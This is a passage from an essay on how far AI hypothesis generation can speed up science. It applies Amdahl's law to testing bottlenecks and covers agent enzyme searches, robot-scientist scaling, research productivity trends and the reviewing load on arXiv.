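In the yeast study, the system had 1,925 hypotheses left over. Generating twice as many would not have increased the number confirmed unless the extra ones included better candidates and the system ranked them near the top.

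### Anthropic's enzyme search

Searching existing data can avoid some, but not all, of the wait for experiments. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) describes how about 950 agents built on Anthropic's Claude searched DNA databases for 21 hours, a total of about 20,000 agent-hours, or more than two years of continuous work for one agent. Anthropic announced in September that the agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes.

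The system's function was still unknown in early October. A DNA sequence can suggest what an enzyme does, especially if it resembles a familiar one, but biologists usually have to make the enzyme and observe it to be sure. More agents might have found more such systems in the same 21 hours, but each would have needed its own laboratory work.

There is also a dispute about who found it first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot access them (The New York Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific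 discovery on its own?*). If people did narrow the search, the result is a poor guide to what 9,500 agents would find without that help.

### How much a slow test holds back the cycle

Suppose a research cycle takes ten weeks, two to write a hypothesis and eight to test it. If a program writes the hypothesis instantly, the cycle still takes eight weeks, so it is only 1.25 times as fast.

In general, if testing takes a share t of the cycle and hypothesis writing becomes s times as fast, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

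1/(t + (1 − t)/s).

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it for programs in which only some of the steps can run faster. If checking takes 80% of the time (t = 0.8), writing hypotheses twice as fast makes the whole cycle 1.11 times as fast, and writing them ten times as fast makes it 1.22 times as fast. The speedup can't exceed 1/t, which is 1.25 in this case. This limit depends heavily on the field. If checking takes 1% of the time, as it might for a formal proof, the limit is 100.

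The speedup may be even lower than 1.25, because scientists can think about the next hypothesis while the current test runs. If they already do, the laboratory is never idle, and writing hypotheses faster doesn't speed it up.

### Three ways to get more from each week of testing

The formula assumes that the number of tests and the time each one takes stay the same. People who expect large gains from AI can reply that better hypotheses need fewer tests, that simulations can replace some experiments, and that robots can run many experiments at once.

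The next table compares these options for an invented laboratory with the same two weeks of writing and eight weeks of testing. On average, the laboratory confirms one in ten of the hypotheses it writes and tests.

| Weeks per confirmed hypothesis | Two weeks to write each | Written instantly |
|---|---|---|
| One test at a time | 100 | 80 |
| Two in ten hold up | 50 | 40 |
| Simulation rejects half of the false ones | 64 | 44 |
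| Ten tests at once | 28 | 8 |

Doubling the success rate saves 50 weeks, while writing hypotheses instantly saves 20. If ten tests run at once, writing becomes the slowest step, and making it instant makes discovery 3.5 times as fast, compared with 1.25 times when tests run one at a time. Faster hypothesis generation and greater laboratory capacity therefore help more together than separately.

Whether AI raises the success rate is the hardest of these questions to answer. The selection arithmetic implies that choosing from a larger batch helps little if the judge's scores barely correlate with results, and the laboratory studies had too few comparisons to measure an improvement. A system can also avoid tests by reusing earlier results. Brunnsåker and colleagues' ninth hypothesis was that proline lowers yeast's resistance to formic acid. Proline had been the control in an earlier experiment,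 so the system found the relevant data in its records. The data showed no such effect, and the robots did not have to run a new test.

Models also differ in how many experiments they use. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, had models design a simulated material by adjusting 40 ingredients. Measurements were noisy, and each experiment after the first 15 lowered the score. When the models could write their own code, GPT-5.4 ran about 35 experiments on average and Gemini 3.1 about 159. Gemini's materials were better on average, so a laboratory would have to decide whether the improvement justified running over four times as many experiments.

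Simulations work best where scientists already know the governing laws. An engineer can reject most bad bridge designs on a computer because the mechanics of steel are well understood. But a simulator contains only the laws its programmers put in, so it can reveal an unexpected consequence of those laws but not that one of them is wrong. Screening hypotheses by simulation may save time, but if it rejects some true ones, those may be the most interesting.

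Running experiments in parallel is the simplest remedy. If each of the 1,933 yeast hypotheses needed one 20-hour run, one machine would take 4.4 years to test them all, not counting preparation and chemical analysis. Ten machines would take a little over five months. Parallel runs shorten the wait but don't lower the cost of each test, and they work only for hypotheses that already exist. The aminoadipate hypothesis came from the results of an earlier experiment, so extra machines could not have tested it at the start.

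Fast experiments don't remove every limit either. Rowstron and Chadha also built five simulated worlds with invented laws, where a model could run experiments in software for up to 24 hours. Each world had about five hidden rules. GPT-5.5 found all five in the chemistry world, but in the ecology, physics and genetics worlds neither it nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three in any of three attempts. The models didn't have to wait for a laboratory, so their choice of experiments and interpretation of results must have held them back, and better models could still make a large difference there.

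### Would more robot scientists mean more discoveries?

*Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that discovery may follow a new scaling law, in which output depends on the number and ability of robot scientists. The robots would read the literature, operate ordinary laboratory equipment and work in any field. The supply of human researchers is limited, but manufacturers could keep building robots, and each discovery could help the robots make the next.

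Zhang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. They also describe how far current robots are from the machines they imagine. Most current robots follow a fixed procedure in one field and cope badly when a material behaves unexpectedly or an instrument fails.

Ten times as many robots, with ten times the materials and maintenance, could run ten times as many tests but would not necessarily make ten times as many discoveries. Under the *NOVA* cost law with α = 1.5, for example, ten times the attempts would produce only about 4.6 times as many distinct results. Robots that use the same language model might also propose the same experiments.

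Researchers could test the conjecture on a small scale. They could give groups of one, two, four and eight identical robots the same question and the same number of weeks, then count the distinct results that another laboratory can repeat. If the count doubled each time the group doubled, returns to robots would be constant over that range.

### What falling research productivity implies

Economists have measured the effects of a large increase in the scale of human science. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) defined research productivity as the growth rate of some useful output divided by the number of researchers working to improve it. They mostly counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker.

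The best-known example of falling research productivity from Bloom and colleagues is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. Bloom and colleagues also found that productivity fell in medical research and in research on crop yields. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

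These figures measure percentage growth. A field that adds ten findings a year grows by 10% when it has 100 findings and by 1% when it has 1,000. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, its productivity has fallen by 90%, even though the same researchers are finding as much as before. Percentage growth is a sensible measure for chips because buyers care how much better each generation is, but it would exaggerate the decline in productivity if applied to a count of confirmed machine-made theories.

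Whether the trend applies to machine researchers depends on its cause. If researchers have used up the easy ideas, machines will face the same shortage. But part of the decline may come from human limits. For instance, each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, which should slow a model trained on most of the literature much less than it slows a student.

The chip industry offset its falling research productivity by increasing research effort about 7% a year, and a workforce of AI agents could easily grow faster than that. But research spending pays for equipment and experiments as well as thinking, and Bloom and colleagues' measure doesn't separate them. Suppose every project needs fixed amounts of thinking and laboratory time. If the number of agents doubles each year while laboratory capacity grows by 5%, the number of projects can grow by only 5% a year once the laboratories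 are full, which would not have been enough to sustain Moore's law. In real projects, extra thinking can replace some experiments, so the outcome depends on how many it can replace.

### Reviewers are scarce too

Even when research needs no laboratory, someone eventually has to read it. On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. The server's staff call the limit a stopgap response to AI in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

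Moderators on such a server check only whether a paper is suitable to post, and proper review takes far longer. About 400 of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came without code for a proof checker. If an expert needed 20 hours to read each of those, the reading would take 8,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Under the new limit, one person would need 30 years to post all 722.

The Paper Assistant Tool's success in finding mathematical errors suggests that models can take over some of this work. Mathematicians could also ask for a Lean proof with every machine-written paper, so that reviewers would only have to judge whether the result was worth having. Experimental papers have no equivalent of a Lean proof. A reviewer can check the reasoning and the statistics, but usually can't tell from the text whether a cell line was contaminated or a robot dispensed the wrong volume. Another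 laboratory has to repeat the experiment to find out, which takes more scarce laboratory time.
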